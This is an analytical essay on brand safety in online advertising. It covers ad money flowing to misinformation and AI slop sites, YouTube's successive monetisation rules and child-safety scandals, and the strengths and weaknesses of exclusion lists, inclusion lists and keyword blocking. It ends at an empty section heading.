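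Buyers who reward such measures can end up funding "AI slop" sites, which carry mass-produced content that AI generates with little human input. TAG (2026), an advertising industry body that worked with the ANA, estimated that these sites take between 1.3% and 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web. Their ads were viewable 77.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% on clean sites, and less of their traffic was fraudulent. More than 70% of the slop earned a premium grade. It also cost more for each thousand impressions that met the quality requirements, $7.08 against $6.15, so buyers could not avoid it just by avoiding cheap impressions.

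### Limits that failed

Vekaria and colleagues studied whether false content attracts ad money despite buyers' limits. They started with 1,276 misinformation sites from earlier researchers' lists and removed those that were dead or that fact-checking sources disagreed about, leaving 669. Because the auction can produce a different ad on each visit, they crawled every site ten times and clicked on the ads to identify the brands. They found 4,246 ads from 2,068 brands.

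The researchers counted 55 brands as reputable because the brands' websites ranked among the 1,000 most popular. This measures popularity more than reputation, though most of the 55 plainly have a reputation to protect. Ads from these brands appeared on more than half of the sites that used dark pools, in which unrelated sites share a seller's account, and on less than a third of the other sites.

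The "nearly 20%" difference that the paper describes is in percentage points. Sites in pools were at least one and a half times as likely as other sites to carry a reputable brand's ad. This is a correlation, and pooling may not have caused all of it. Sites that join pools are probably trying harder to sell ads, and may have more visitors and ad space, which would attract more brands anyway. Some sites outside the pools carried ads from the same brands, so pooling wasn't necessary to get them.

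The brands' replies are better evidence that limits failed. The researchers sent each of the 55 brands screenshots and asked whether it had meant to advertise there and whether it used a brand safety service. Eleven replied. Eight said they had been unaware of the ads and had not intended them, and four confirmed that they used a service that had not kept the ads off the site. Since these four had asked for a content limit, neither the missing goal nor an unused control can fully explain their ads. But four companies are too few to show how common this is, and the 44 that did not reply may have been more careless or less willing to talk.

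A limit can fail because a classifier has rated the page wrongly, because nobody has rated it, or because the seller has concealed which page the ad space is on, for example through dark pooling. Vekaria and colleagues also found that less than a quarter of bid requests included the standard record of every company involved in the sale, which a buyer would need to trace the ad space to its source.

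### The cost of refusing a site

An exchange that rejects a misinformation site loses its fee on every ad the site would have shown, while the advertiser bears most of the embarrassment if the exchange accepts the site. The ANA calculated in its complete 2023 report that transaction costs, mainly the fees of demand-side and supply-side platforms, took 29% of each dollar advertisers spent.

If fees deter exchanges from refusing sites, exchanges should be slowest to drop the most visited sites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues compared the ad networks' direct ties to misinformation sites in December 2021 and January 2024, before and after Google, Microsoft and others signed the EU's strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation in June 2022. The code is a voluntary agreement to stop advertising from funding disinformation. The researchers counted a tie only if the site named the network in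 a public file and the network's own file confirmed the account.

Google had dropped 51% of the misinformation sites and Amazon 37%, but Google's cuts fell overwhelmingly on small sites. It no longer had ties to 96% of those in the bottom fifth by traffic, but had kept almost all of the most popular. In July 2024, networks that had signed the code still accepted more than a third of the misinformation sites that published the necessary file.

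A desire for volume is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Misinformation sites are often short-lived, and a small one may have stopped selling ads on its own. The networks may also have judged some of the popular sites unreliable but not deliberately false, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. A comparison group of reliable sites would have shown whether Google was losing small sites of every kind. Papadogiannakis and colleagues did not include one because they were asking whether ads had disappeared from misinformation sites, not whether the code had caused any change. They found that the ads had not disappeared, but their results do not explain why.

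Google's partner programme has a similar problem. It lets approved companies manage many publishers' ad space through one account. Google's policies prohibit ads on sites that make unreliable claims, but Vekaria and colleagues linked 27 misinformation sites to these partners. It is unclear from Google's public documents whether Google or the partner must check each site. The sites may have got into the programme because the partners earned money from them, or because Google and the partner each assumed the other had checked.

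Advertisers gave their agencies a different incentive, which was to save money. In 35 interviews for the ANA, the investigations firm Kroll heard that agencies' performance pay often depended on how much they saved the advertiser. One former exchange manager described the aim as getting "the same amount of media and same audience with less money". An agency paid this way has little reason to avoid a cheap site. However, most of Kroll's interviewees worked for intermediaries, so they had an interest in blaming advertisers.

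### Buyers who did not look

The same interviewees insisted that any buyer who wanted full records of every impression, called log files, could get them. Kroll found that many buyers did not know what log files were. At the advertisers, lawyers and procurement staff often negotiated the contracts and finance staff checked the invoices, so the marketers who ran the campaigns saw neither.

Differences between buyers in the same market also suggest that care matters. In the first quarter of 2026, the half of the ANA's participants with the better results bought ads on about 33,000 sites and apps, while the other half bought on about 67,000. The better half had 0.6% of their ads outside low-risk content, compared with 2.5% for the rest. But they spent a slightly larger share on made-for-advertising sites, at 1.1% against 0.8%. TAG found that the share of spending that went to AI slop ranged from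 0.11% for one advertiser to 13.84% for another.

However, buyers who tried to get data on their own ads often could not. Sixty-seven companies volunteered for the ANA's 2023 study, but 46 dropped out because of legal and other obstacles to getting their data from DSPs, exchanges and verification vendors (companies paid to rate content and check placements). Nearly half of the 67 had contracts that gave them no direct right to their DSP's data. These were large advertisers with a trade body's support, and smaller companies would presumably have found it harder. Neglect by buyers is therefore only part of the explanation, since many had signed contracts that left them unable to check whether their controls worked.

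Crawling studies cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because a crawler records only the ad that won the auction. An ad from a company that set no content limit looks the same as one from a company whose limit failed. To tell them apart, researchers would have to match each bad placement with the campaign's settings, the page's rating at the time of the bid, and the seller's account.

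One brand that replied to Vekaria and colleagues had paid Integral Ad Science, a verification vendor, to rate content. The researchers had a screenshot of the brand's ad on a misinformation site, but the vendor had not flagged the site, and the brand could not find it in the logs from its DSP. The brand suspected dark pooling.

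## YouTube's rules on which videos may carry ads, and the failures that followed

Google hosts every YouTube video and knows which one carried each ad, so dark pooling would not help a channel there. In 2017, however, Google often did not know what the videos contained. Over the next two years it tightened the conditions for carrying ads several times, and two new scandals, both involving children, exposed problems that its checks had missed.

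### Safer defaults and 10,000 views

The first changes, in March 2017, were the safer default settings and account-wide exclusions that Schindler promised advertisers. The new default protected advertisers who never opened the settings, but only if Google had categorized the video correctly. L'Oréal had just complained that Google had failed to do this. The exclusions kept ads off only those channels that someone had already identified.

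According to MarTech, on 6 April YouTube began requiring channels to have 10,000 lifetime views before their videos could carry ads. YouTube (2017) presented this mainly as a way to stop people from re-uploading other makers' videos to collect the ad money. It said the threshold would also give it enough information to check whether a channel followed the rules, and that it would start reviewing each new applicant within weeks. YouTube did not specify in the announcement whether people or software would do the reviews.

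The 10,000-view minimum cost video makers little. At the $5 to $8 per thousand views that The Times reported, that many views bring in at most $80, before Google takes its share. The minimum was also a weak barrier on its own. *Beautiful Nasheed* had more than 11 times the required views, so only the review could have stopped a channel like the one that posted it.

In June, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, announced that YouTube would keep videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content if they broke none of its rules, but would show them behind a warning, without ads or comments.

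### Cartoons that were not for children

The next failure involved videos aimed at small children. Since at least 2014, channels had been uploading clips in which familiar characters did frightening or sexual things. In one imitation of the cartoon *Peppa Pig*, a dentist painfully pulls out Peppa's teeth. The makers filled their titles and descriptions with phrases like "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", so parents and YouTube's software could mistake the clips for ordinary children's videos. Many of the clips carried ads, and some got into YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for children.

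In June 2017, five months before the scandal broke, YouTube barred ads from any video showing family characters in violent, offensive or otherwise inappropriate behaviour, even as comedy or satire. Press reports that November showed that many such videos were still on the site. Wright reported in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, posted on 22 November, that YouTube had removed ads from 3 million videos since June, and from another 500,000 after applying the policy more strictly.

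These numbers include only the videos that YouTube found, so they don't measure how many it missed. But judging by the second figure, at least one in seven of the videos that should have lost their ads under the stricter standard had kept them through the first round.

Software searched for suspect videos and passed them to human reviewers, whose decisions were not always easy. Wright, a vice president of product management at YouTube, gave the examples of cartoons made for adults and adults who dress up as children's characters at comic conventions. Both could be suitable for some audiences but not others.

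The scandal also extended to videos of real children. Toy Freaks, a channel on which a father filmed his two daughters, often frightened or crying, had more than 8.5 million subscribers and was among the 100 most viewed on YouTube. Neither a minimum audience requirement nor a rule about cartoon characters could have excluded it. YouTube closed the channel in November 2017, and the authorities brought no charges against the father. Wright wrote that YouTube had just widened its policy to cover videos that might endanger a child even if the uploader meant no harm, and had closed more than 50 channels in a week.

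Reporters had also found sexual comments under innocent videos of children. Some of the videos carried ads, and several large advertisers suspended their spending again. YouTube responded by turning off all comments on any video of a minor where it found such comments.

### Ten thousand people

In December 2017, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, promised more human reviewers. In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, she set a goal of having more than 10,000 people across Google working in 2018 on content that might break its rules. Some publications reported this as 10,000 new jobs. Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out that the figure was a total and that Wojcicki had not given the starting number, so nobody outside Google could tell how large the increase was.

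At the upload rate Google cited that spring, 10,000 people who only watched videos for eight hours a day could see about 14% of new uploads. In practice they also had to deal with comments and Google's other services, so they could look only at what software or users had flagged. Wojcicki described a loop in which software flags videos, people judge them, and their judgments train the software to flag better.

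Since June, she reported, staff had reviewed nearly 2 million videos for violent extremism, and YouTube had removed more than 150,000. Software had flagged 98% of the videos YouTube was now removing for this reason. That figure covers only removed videos, so it doesn't measure what share of all extremist videos the software caught. If another 150,000 extremist videos had stayed on the site unnoticed, it would still have been 98%.

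Wojcicki also reported that YouTube removed nearly 70% of violent extremist content within eight hours of upload, and nearly half within two. These figures must also leave out videos YouTube had not found. Even so, this was an improvement on the system in March, which had relied mostly on users' flags.

This progress, however, was limited to videos of violent extremism. Wojcicki wrote that YouTube had only begun to train its software on child safety and hate speech. Software trained on extremist videos would not necessarily recognise a disturbing cartoon.

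### A thousand subscribers

On 16 January 2018, YouTube raised the minimum audience a channel needed to carry ads to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous 12 months. The rule applied to new channels immediately and to existing ones from 20 February (YouTube, 2018). Reuters, in Fortune's *YouTube Has a New Tool in Its Quest to Please Advertisers* (2018), called the change Google's second attempt in less than a year to protect advertisers.

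Google did not publish the number of channels that lost their ads, describing it only as "significant". Of these channels, 99% had made less than $100 in the past year, and 90% had made less than $2.50 in the past month. Google (2018) said the remaining channels accounted for more than 95% of the audience that advertisers could reach on YouTube. Google could therefore remove ads from a great many channels where they might have appeared beside offensive videos, and lose less than 5% of the audience it could offer advertisers.

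The new minimum was also harder to reach by trickery than 10,000 views. At two minutes a view, a channel would need 120,000 views within a year to reach 4,000 hours of watch time, slightly more than *Beautiful Nasheed* had when The Times found it.

But a size requirement excludes only small channels, and some of the worst trouble had come from big ones. Toy Freaks would easily have met it, as would Logan Paul, one of YouTube's biggest stars, who had caused outrage a few weeks earlier with a video from a Japanese forest known for suicides. YouTube acknowledged in the same announcement that "a single, large channel" could also affect how advertisers saw the site, and said it would ask video makers for ideas.

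Paul's channel had belonged to Google Preferred, a package of channels that Google had chosen mainly for their popularity with viewers aged 18 to 34. Walmart and Johnson & Johnson had kept buying the package during the boycott because it seemed safer. From early 2018, people would review every channel in it, and ads would run only on videos that Google had verified as meeting its advertising guidelines. Google expected to finish the reviews by mid-February in the United States and by the end of March elsewhere.

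This was close to the fail-safe that advertisers had demanded in 2017, because videos were checked before ads ran on them instead of after a complaint. Google could do this because the package covered only about the most popular 5% of YouTube. Elsewhere, Google automatically evaluated channels that met the minimum, using signals such as earlier rule violations and reports of spam. It also promised advertisers a choice of three levels of caution and was testing reports from outside verification vendors.

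### The comments below the video

On 17 February 2019, a video blogger named Matt Watson posted a 20-minute film about YouTube videos of young girls doing gymnastics or posing in front of a mirror. The Independent described the videos as entirely innocent, the kind parents might shoot and share with friends. In the comments below the videos, some people posted timestamps so that others could skip to moments when a child was in a position they found arousing. Watson also showed that when someone clicked on one of these videos, YouTube recommended more like it.

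His film had 1.7 million views by Wednesday. Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri (2019) reported in *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim* that Nestlé's US companies, the games company Epic and the food maker Dr. Oetker had suspended their YouTube ads. People with knowledge of the matter told them that Disney had too. YouTube said that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in question over the previous 60 days, and that it would refund the money.

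AT&T also left, a month after ending a boycott of nearly two years, although there was no evidence that any of its ads had run on the videos, according to Tubefilter (2019). When the company returned to YouTube, its chief brand officer, Fiona Carter, had said it wanted "a near-zero chance" of appearing next to objectionable content. It had previously demanded certainty.

None of the checks that Google had added since 2017 directly addressed this problem. The channels could meet the audience requirements, and a reviewer who watched an entire video of a gymnastics routine would rightly have approved it. The review covered only the video, but the advertiser's name appeared on the same page as the comments, which strangers could keep adding for years afterward.

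YouTube had known about such comments since 2017, but its rule then was to turn comments off after it had found bad ones. On 28 February 2019 it moved to turning them off in advance. Newcomb (2019), in *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments*, reported that YouTube had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos that "could be subject to predatory behavior". It let some channels keep comments if they actively moderated them and could show that the risk was low. It also introduced a new comment classifier, which it described as twice as effective as the old one.

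The comment ban was blunt but probably right. Judging billions of comments one at a time leaves many chances to miss a harmful one, and turning comments off removes that risk. The ban also affected families and teachers who had posted harmless videos. YouTube acknowledged that video makers felt they had lost a valuable way to reach their audiences.

### Recommendations

Turning off comments did not change what YouTube recommended. Three researchers came across the problem with recommendations by accident while mapping political channels in Brazil. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019), in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, describe how they and Yasodora Córdova started with 451 channels: political channels, conspiracy channels and the 250 most popular. Adding the channels recommended by the owners of those 451 brought the total to 1,851. They then followed YouTube's "related channels"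 suggestions for five steps, which produced a network of 12,341 channels.

One cluster in this network consisted of about 50 sexually suggestive channels, some of which featured girls under 18. The researchers collected YouTube's top 20 recommendations for each of the most viewed videos on these channels since January 2018, then grouped the recommended channels by how densely they linked to one another. One group consisted mostly of channels with videos of lightly dressed small children swimming or doing the splits. Most of the videos the researchers inspected had only three or four views, but one, in which the child was barely dressed, had more than 250,000.

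A parent's video of a child in a pool is harmless on its own, but software can gather many such videos from different families' channels and recommend them to someone who has just watched one. The series can then serve a purpose that none of the parents intended. Rating each video separately cannot detect this harm, because it comes from the grouping.

The study is limited because the researchers looked at only a few of the children's videos and recorded the suggestions returned by YouTube's data service, which may differ from what real viewers saw. More than half of the channels in the network eventually led to the suggestive cluster through suggestions, but usually only after more than ten clicks, so few people would get there by chance from a news or music channel. Watson's film showed the more worrying route, in which someone already watching one such video immediately got more of them.

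The New York Times published the findings in June 2019. It had told YouTube beforehand that the problems from February were continuing, and YouTube removed some of the videos but left many others up (Tubefilter, 2019). Jennifer O'Connor, YouTube's product director for trust and safety, disputed that the recommendation system was keeping the problem going, but YouTube announced that month that it had limited recommendations of tens of millions of videos showing minors in risky situations. YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* stated that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, did not break its rules.

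YouTube also removed the "related channels" feature while the newspaper was waiting for the company's comments, so nobody can now repeat the study. YouTube said people rarely used the feature.

### What the rules cost video makers

YouTube's rules took ads off some harmless videos as well as dangerous ones. When YouTube's software classifies a video as unsuitable for most advertisers, a yellow icon appears beside it in the maker's account, and the video earns little or nothing. Wojcicki admitted the problem in a December 2017 letter to video makers, writing that they had told the company "loud and clear" that it must stop demonetising videos by mistake (YouTube, 2017). Her remedy was more human reviewers, which she also offered advertisers.

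Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid when bad videos are rare. In late 2020, YouTube estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views were of videos that broke its rules. Suppose that 170 of every 100,000 videos are unfit for ads. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will flag 153 bad videos and 998 good ones. It will judge about 99% of all videos correctly, but 87% of the videos that get the yellow icon will be fit for ads. The real proportion should be lower, because some videos are unsuitable for advertisers without breaking YouTube's rules, so unfit videos are more common than in this example.

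Google could reduce these errors by having the software flag fewer videos, but it would then miss more of the bad ones. Its incentives after 2017 favoured flagging. If the software wrongly demonetises a video that would have earned $500, Google loses its share of $225 and the creator loses $275. If it wrongly approves a video and a newspaper finds an ad on it, Google may lose an advertiser as large as AT&T.

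A video's maker can appeal and have a person review it, but a successful appeal may come too late. Suppose the same video gets 100,000 views, 60,000 of them in the first three days, and a reviewer restores the ads on the fourth day. If no ads ran in the meantime, the maker has lost $165 of the $275, because YouTube can't sell ads on views that have already happened. News channels probably suffer most, because few people watch news that is a week old.

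In a pilot reported in April 2018, YouTube asked 15 video makers to describe the contents of their videos before publishing them (Tubefilter, 2018). These descriptions give the software information it would otherwise have to infer, but makers may describe their videos as more innocent than they are, as the people behind the fake *Peppa Pig* cartoons had done with their titles.

Outsiders still cannot easily judge how often YouTube demonetises videos wrongly or how often appeals succeed. Woods (2026) points out in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* that YouTube's transparency reports count the videos it removes but not those that stay up and lose their ads. Woods argues that YouTube demonetises too little, but the missing figures would also help video makers who think it demonetises too much.

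Losing ads also hurts some creators more than others. A provocateur with paying supporters is hurt less by the yellow icon than a history teacher who relies on ads. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (2024), a study of controversial channels, notes that ways of earning money outside YouTube's own tools have become increasingly common, and cites earlier research on how far-right and misogynist channels make money.

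### The rules in 2026

More than 3 million video makers now belong to YouTube's revenue-sharing programme. In August 2026, YouTube announced the first significant changes to the programme since 2018. From February 2027, newcomers who want a share of ad revenue will need 8,000 hours of viewing in a year, double the present figure, or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. YouTube justified its 2018 minimum partly as a way to keep ad money from bad actors, according to NewscastStudio's *YouTube tightens Partner Program requirements, raises bar for Shorts monetization* (2026). This time it cited the site's growth and a wish to reward active makers. Existing members keep their place whatever their size, but from the same date they will share in Shorts revenue only while they have at least 10 million Shorts views over the past 90 days. The new rules do not change what existing members earn from longer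 videos, including objectionable ones.

Google has also begun to examine channels in groups. *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a three-page paper by Google researchers about a system for finding networks of channels that secretly belong to one operation and publish cheap AI-made videos. One AI agent coordinates three specialist agents, then decides whether the cluster is a coordinated operation. Judging videos one by one can miss these networks because operators can vary each video slightly so that none matches another exactly. The system is in early use, according to the paper, which gives no test results.

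The most favourable outside judgment of YouTube's controls comes from the Media Rating Council, a US industry body that audits how media companies measure audiences and ads. In June 2026 the council accredited YouTube for brand safety for the sixth year running and included Shorts for the first time, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Earns MRC Brand-Safety Accreditation For Shorts* (2026).

A process audit can establish that a company has the controls it claims to have, applies them consistently and reports the results honestly. This is useful because advertisers in 2017 had to rely on Google's own assurances. But a sound process can still miss rare and serious failures. If 100 of the programme's 3 million members were running hateful channels, an auditor who picked 1,000 members at random would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. And if YouTube's rules allow a video to carry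 ads, running them is not a process failure, even if an advertiser objects.

### A hundred channels and $13.3 million

Four months after the accreditation, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit campaign group, published *Monetising Hate* (2026), which covers 100 English-language channels that published what GDI classes as hate speech. GDI estimates that these channels will bring in $13.3 million in ad revenue in 2026, of which YouTube will keep about $6 million. One channel accounts for $2.2 million a year. *The ad industry knows it's funding online hate* (Reade, 2026) reports that this channel's host appeared to encourage an arson attack on migrant camps. In September the channel was still showing ads and still carried content that GDI thought might break YouTube's rules and German law.

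GDI used five large language models to label 19,297 videos published between January and August, and its analysts checked 200 by hand. If the analysts chose the 200 at random, they could estimate the models' overall error rate to within a few percentage points. But 200 videos are only two per channel, too few to confirm that a particular channel belongs on the list.

Woods, GDI's policy research director, acknowledges that GDI used a definition of hate based on the Council of Europe's, which is broader than YouTube's, and that YouTube permits much of what GDI flagged. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* bans content that "promotes violence or hatred" against people because of attributes that include religion and immigration status. Clare Melford, GDI's chief executive, told Breese (2026), in *Ad industry must stop funding hate, whistleblowers warn*, that in practice a channel can repeatedly describe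 Muslims or migrants as criminals and is unlikely to lose its ads unless it specifically incites violence.

Melford wants YouTube to let advertisers control whether they pay for lawful videos, not to take those videos down. That is a fair distinction, and Google drew it in 2017 when it promised to remove ads from content attacking people for their race or religion. Advertisers could reasonably expect that promise to cover some videos that YouTube's hate speech policy allows.

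The dollar figures are much less certain than the existence of the channels. YouTube does not publish what each channel earns, so an outsider has to multiply its views by an assumed rate. If the true rate is half the assumed one, the true total is half the estimate. YouTube's $6 million share adds no independent evidence, since it is calculated as the standard 45% of that total. GDI also had to extend eight months of estimates, worth about $9 million, to a full year. The total may include money from harmless videos on the same channels, but it leaves out every hateful channel that is not among the 100.

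The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated that YouTube earned up to $13.4 million a year from 96 channels that dispute climate science, according to Tubefilter's *Despite YouTube's moderation efforts, a "new climate denial" is slipping through* (2024). CyberWell looked for the ads themselves, which involves less guesswork. Its report *Monetized Antisemitism on YouTube* found ads on 24% of the antisemitic English videos in its collection and 36% of the Arabic ones. An ad on a video proves that the advertiser's name appeared there, but not that the video's maker was paid, because YouTube also runs ads on channels that receive no share of the revenue.

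The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) has an interest in reporting a large figure because it campaigns for regulation of harmful content that makes money. In the report, it asks the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom to question YouTube about such content. A YouTube spokesperson told Reade that the company had not yet seen the report, enforces its hate speech policy regardless of a channel's size, and would act quickly on any content that broke its rules. YouTube could settle much of the argument over the dollar figures by publishing what the 100 channels earned.

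The critics disagree about why the ads are still there. A senior advertising executive, speaking pseudonymously to Breese, believed that platforms could solve the problem within weeks but "don't because it makes too much money". Woods finds this implausible, since $6 million is about one ten-thousandth of the $60 billion that YouTube took in from ads and subscriptions in 2025. He thinks it more likely that enforcement takes staff time and loses goodwill among video makers, while YouTube loses very little by doing nothing. His explanation fits the earlier episodes better. In February 2019 the sum at stake was under $8,000, but YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos once Disney and Nestlé had left.

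## Exclusion lists, keyword blocking and lists of approved sites

YouTube sets one standard for all its advertisers, but no single company sets one for the open web. Advertisers who want a stricter or different standard can give their ad-buying software a list of sites or keywords to block, or a list of approved sites.

The advertiser, its agency or a verification vendor writes an exclusion list and loads it into the DSP, which ignores bid requests from any listed site, app or channel. With an inclusion list, the DSP bids only on approved sites. A keyword list excludes pages that contain certain words in their address or text. If the software finds a listed word, it does not bid or, where a vendor checks the page after the sale, it stops the ad from appearing.

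The choice of list matters most for sites that nobody has considered yet. If a hate site opens tomorrow, ads can run there under an exclusion list until somebody finds the site and adds it. An inclusion list keeps ads off that site, but also off a good local news site that opens the same day. A newspaper may publish a screenshot of an ad on the hate site, but few people notice when the advertiser misses a few customers and the news site loses some revenue.

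The ANA called exclusion lists "largely ineffective in practice" in its 2023 report, because new sites appear every day. In its survey of marketers, 26% used only exclusion lists, 6% used only inclusion lists, and 59% used both. A quarter of those asked did not know how often they updated their inclusion lists.

Inclusion lists can fail too. The ANA warns that when one exchange buys ad space from another, the extra step can break the filter. People also approve the wrong sites. The report's example is Herald Weekly, a made-for-advertising site with AI-generated articles, whose name sounds as respectable as the Herald Tribune's.

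### Sleeping Giants and Breitbart

Exclusion lists work best against well-known sites that keep their names, such as Breitbart. After the 2016 US election, the anonymous Twitter account Sleeping Giants began posting screenshots of ads on Breitbart and sending them to the advertisers, and it encouraged its followers to do the same. Automated buying had put ads for the glasses retailer Warby Parker on the site, though the company said it would not buy ads from Breitbart directly, according to Digiday's *In response to complaints, some brands are pulling ads placed on Breitbart*.

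A company could easily comply with the campaign by adding one line to its exclusion list. Sleeping Giants posted instructions for doing so and kept a running list of companies that had confirmed they had left.

By February 2017 the group counted more than 1,000 such advertisers. Fortune (2017) looked at the site itself that month, without relying on the group's count, and found few if any ads for large consumer brands. Most were for diet supplements and conservative newsletters. By 2018 the group's tactics had led thousands of advertisers to pull ads from Breitbart and other sites, according to eMarketer's *Here's One Way to Measure Ad Boycott Pressures*.

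In a letter that the Columbia Journalism Review quotes, Breitbart accused the Sleeping Giants campaign of deception. It alleged that the campaign used bots to make ads appear, and scripts that made it easy for users to send screenshots to advertisers, who took them for customer feedback. If so, the number of complaints was a poor measure of customer opinion. But a bot's visit sets off a real auction, so the screenshots would still have shown that the advertisers' software would buy space on Breitbart.

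Blocking a site did not always work. Fortune reported in March 2017 that advertisers also had to check that their ads ran in the spots they had bid for, because third parties could divert them elsewhere. According to Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018), Uber said it had asked its agency, Fetch, to keep its ads off Breitbart, but they appeared there anyway.

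Uber then paused a tenth of its ad spending, expecting to lose new users. According to *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* (Rowe, 2021), Uber saw no such loss, and after more experiments it concluded that $100 million of its $150 million budget was unnecessary. Uber accused Fetch of billing it for fraudulent ads and claiming credit for app downloads that the ads had not caused. Fetch rejected the claims, sued for $19.7 million in unpaid bills, and said its work had helped Uber register more than 35 million riders.

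### JPMorgan Chase reverses the default

In March 2017, The New York Times told JPMorgan Chase that one of its ads was running on a site called Hillary 4 Prison, according to the trade publication Marketing Dive. At the time, the bank's ads were appearing on about 400,000 sites a month.

According to a summary of the newspaper's account by WARC, a marketing research company, the bank then went through 30 days of site addresses and found that only 12,000 of them, or 3%, had led to any activity beyond an impression. An employee opened each one and rejected 7,000 that did not meet the bank's requirements. The remaining 5,000 became the inclusion list.

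At a minute per site, one person could check 12,000 sites in 200 hours, or five working weeks, but would need more than three years to check all 400,000. Checking by hand is therefore practical for sites, though not for individual impressions, once software has removed the sites where the ads drew no response.

The bank's chief marketing officer, Kristin Lemkau, reported little change in the cost of impressions or the visibility of the ads, and no decline in performance. She also said, "It's only been a few days", so the New York Times headline, "Same Results", was too strong.

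A few days are not enough to detect a modest loss. Suppose the ads normally bring in 1,000 new customers in that time. Chance will often move that number by 60 in either direction, so nobody would notice a real fall of 5%. Some customers also open an account weeks after seeing an ad. And the bank had no comparison group that still saw ads on the old sites, so a seasonal rise in demand could have hidden a loss.

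The 30-day check is better evidence than the days after the cut. If 388,000 sites had produced nothing but impressions, the bank could drop them without losing clicks, though it might lose some people who saw an ad there and acted on it later. The 7,000 rejected sites had produced some activity, which the bank gave up, hoping to do as well by spending the same money elsewhere.

It also matters how many of the ads had been running on the dropped sites, but these accounts don't include that figure. When General Motors analysed its campaigns in 2018, it found ads on more than 800,000 sites and other web properties, but 28,000 of them carried 99% of the impressions. If JPMorgan's ads were similarly concentrated, most of the sites it cut had carried very few of them. Uber's experience suggests that cutting sites may also do no visible harm when the ads are achieving little anywhere.

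The ANA describes a somewhat better test by General Motors, whose ads had repeatedly appeared on questionable sites despite its exclusion lists. The company tried inclusion lists of 15,000 and 4,000 sites at the same time, judged them by measures it had chosen in advance, and found that neither hurt performance. Running both at once guards against seasonal effects, because any harm from the shorter list should show up in comparison with the longer one. However, the ANA gives no figures for the results.

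JPMorgan's list grew from 5,000 sites to about 10,000 in six months, according to Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March*. Ken Van Every, of the ad-buying platform DataXu, thought publishers had probably asked the bank to add their sites.

The bank applied the same approach to YouTube, where it bought no ads for about six months after the extremist video reports. Its staff built a tool that scores channels using 17 filters, including subscriber count, language and comments, and approved 3,000 of YouTube's 5 million channels, according to Marketing Dive. An employee audits each channel before the bank approves it. In Digiday's *'It's certainly never going to end'*, Carrie Lindsay, who managed the bank's media buying, said the bank had been working on a way to "flip the whole industry standard of running on a blacklist" even before the scandal.

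The tool had a 99.9% success rate in testing. Even if one impression in a thousand was still misplaced, the error should be less serious than an ad on an Isis video, because a person had approved every channel.

James Sowter of Essence, the agency for the telecoms company BT, said that using an inclusion list on YouTube had reduced the risk to BT's reputation, "but sometimes at the expense of scale and efficiency". His account appears on Google's marketing site, Think with Google, and Google earns more when advertisers buy widely. How much an advertiser loses by using a list probably depends on its product. A national bank can find customers on any popular site, but a maker of fly-fishing rods may need hundreds of small sites that large agencies don't know about.

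If every advertiser copied JPMorgan, small sites would lose business, and so would the companies that handle ads between them and advertisers. Eric Franchi, co-founder of the advertising technology company Undertone, told The New York Times that the prospects were "pretty dim" for a company paid a percentage of the ads it handles if its volume fell by 95%. The ANA suggests, as a compromise, that advertisers spend 95% of their budget through inclusion lists and use the other 5% to find new sites worth adding.

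Few advertisers seem to have gone as far as JPMorgan. In the ANA's 2024 benchmark, the average campaign still ran on about 23,000 sites, according to AdExchanger, and the averages for early 2026 were higher.

### Blocking by word

Many advertisers find it too crude to allow or block a whole news site, because one page may cover a massacre and the next a film premiere. Keyword lists are meant to separate such pages. They are easy to understand and quick to use. An airline can block the word "crash" within minutes of an accident, before anyone has rated the new articles.

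But software that matches words does not account for context. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019) collects examples from publishers and from its own tests. An article about wildlife returning to Chernobyl lost ads because it contained the word "disaster", and a report on the first image of a black hole lost them because it contained "violent". Hearst, a magazine publisher, found that lists often blocked articles about the Duchess of Sussex because her title contains the letters s-e-x. A false story about a miracle cure can still pass the filter if it uses none of the listed words.

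These errors do the most harm to publishers whose subject is on the list. CHEQ estimated that keyword lists blocked 57% of safe articles on news sites in general, but 73% on LGBTQ sites. "Lesbian" and "same sex" were common entries, and the news site PinkNews called including such words a "death sentence" for its advertising revenue. A general newspaper can run other stories without the blocked words, but PinkNews can hardly avoid "lesbian". Any of the terms "HIV", "same-sex" and "sexual" could block a profile of Jonathan Van Ness, a presenter of the television show *Queer Eye*.

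During the Covid-19 pandemic, keyword blocking affected much of the news at once, because advertisers added "coronavirus" and "Covid-19" to their lists just as readers were turning to news sites in large numbers. The updated 2020 edition of CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* mentions a USA Today guide to Tom Hanks's feel-good films, which the lists blocked because it said the actor had caught the virus. In Britain, according to Allan's *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse* (2026), the lists would have blocked public health information as well as articles about Joe Wicks, who was giving children exercise lessons online.

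CHEQ put US news sites' losses from blocklists at $1.3 billion between February and June 2020, assuming that the lists eliminated 80% of the ad revenue on every coronavirus story. But it judged only about 60% of the blocked stories safe for most advertisers, which would bring the loss from mistaken blocking to about $0.8 billion. In Britain, the trade body Newsworks predicted that publishers would lose up to £50 million. Six years later, The Media Leader's *Newsworks revives Back Don't Block campaign as keyword blocklist fears rise* reported the £50 million as a loss that had occurred.

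### Why the lists grow

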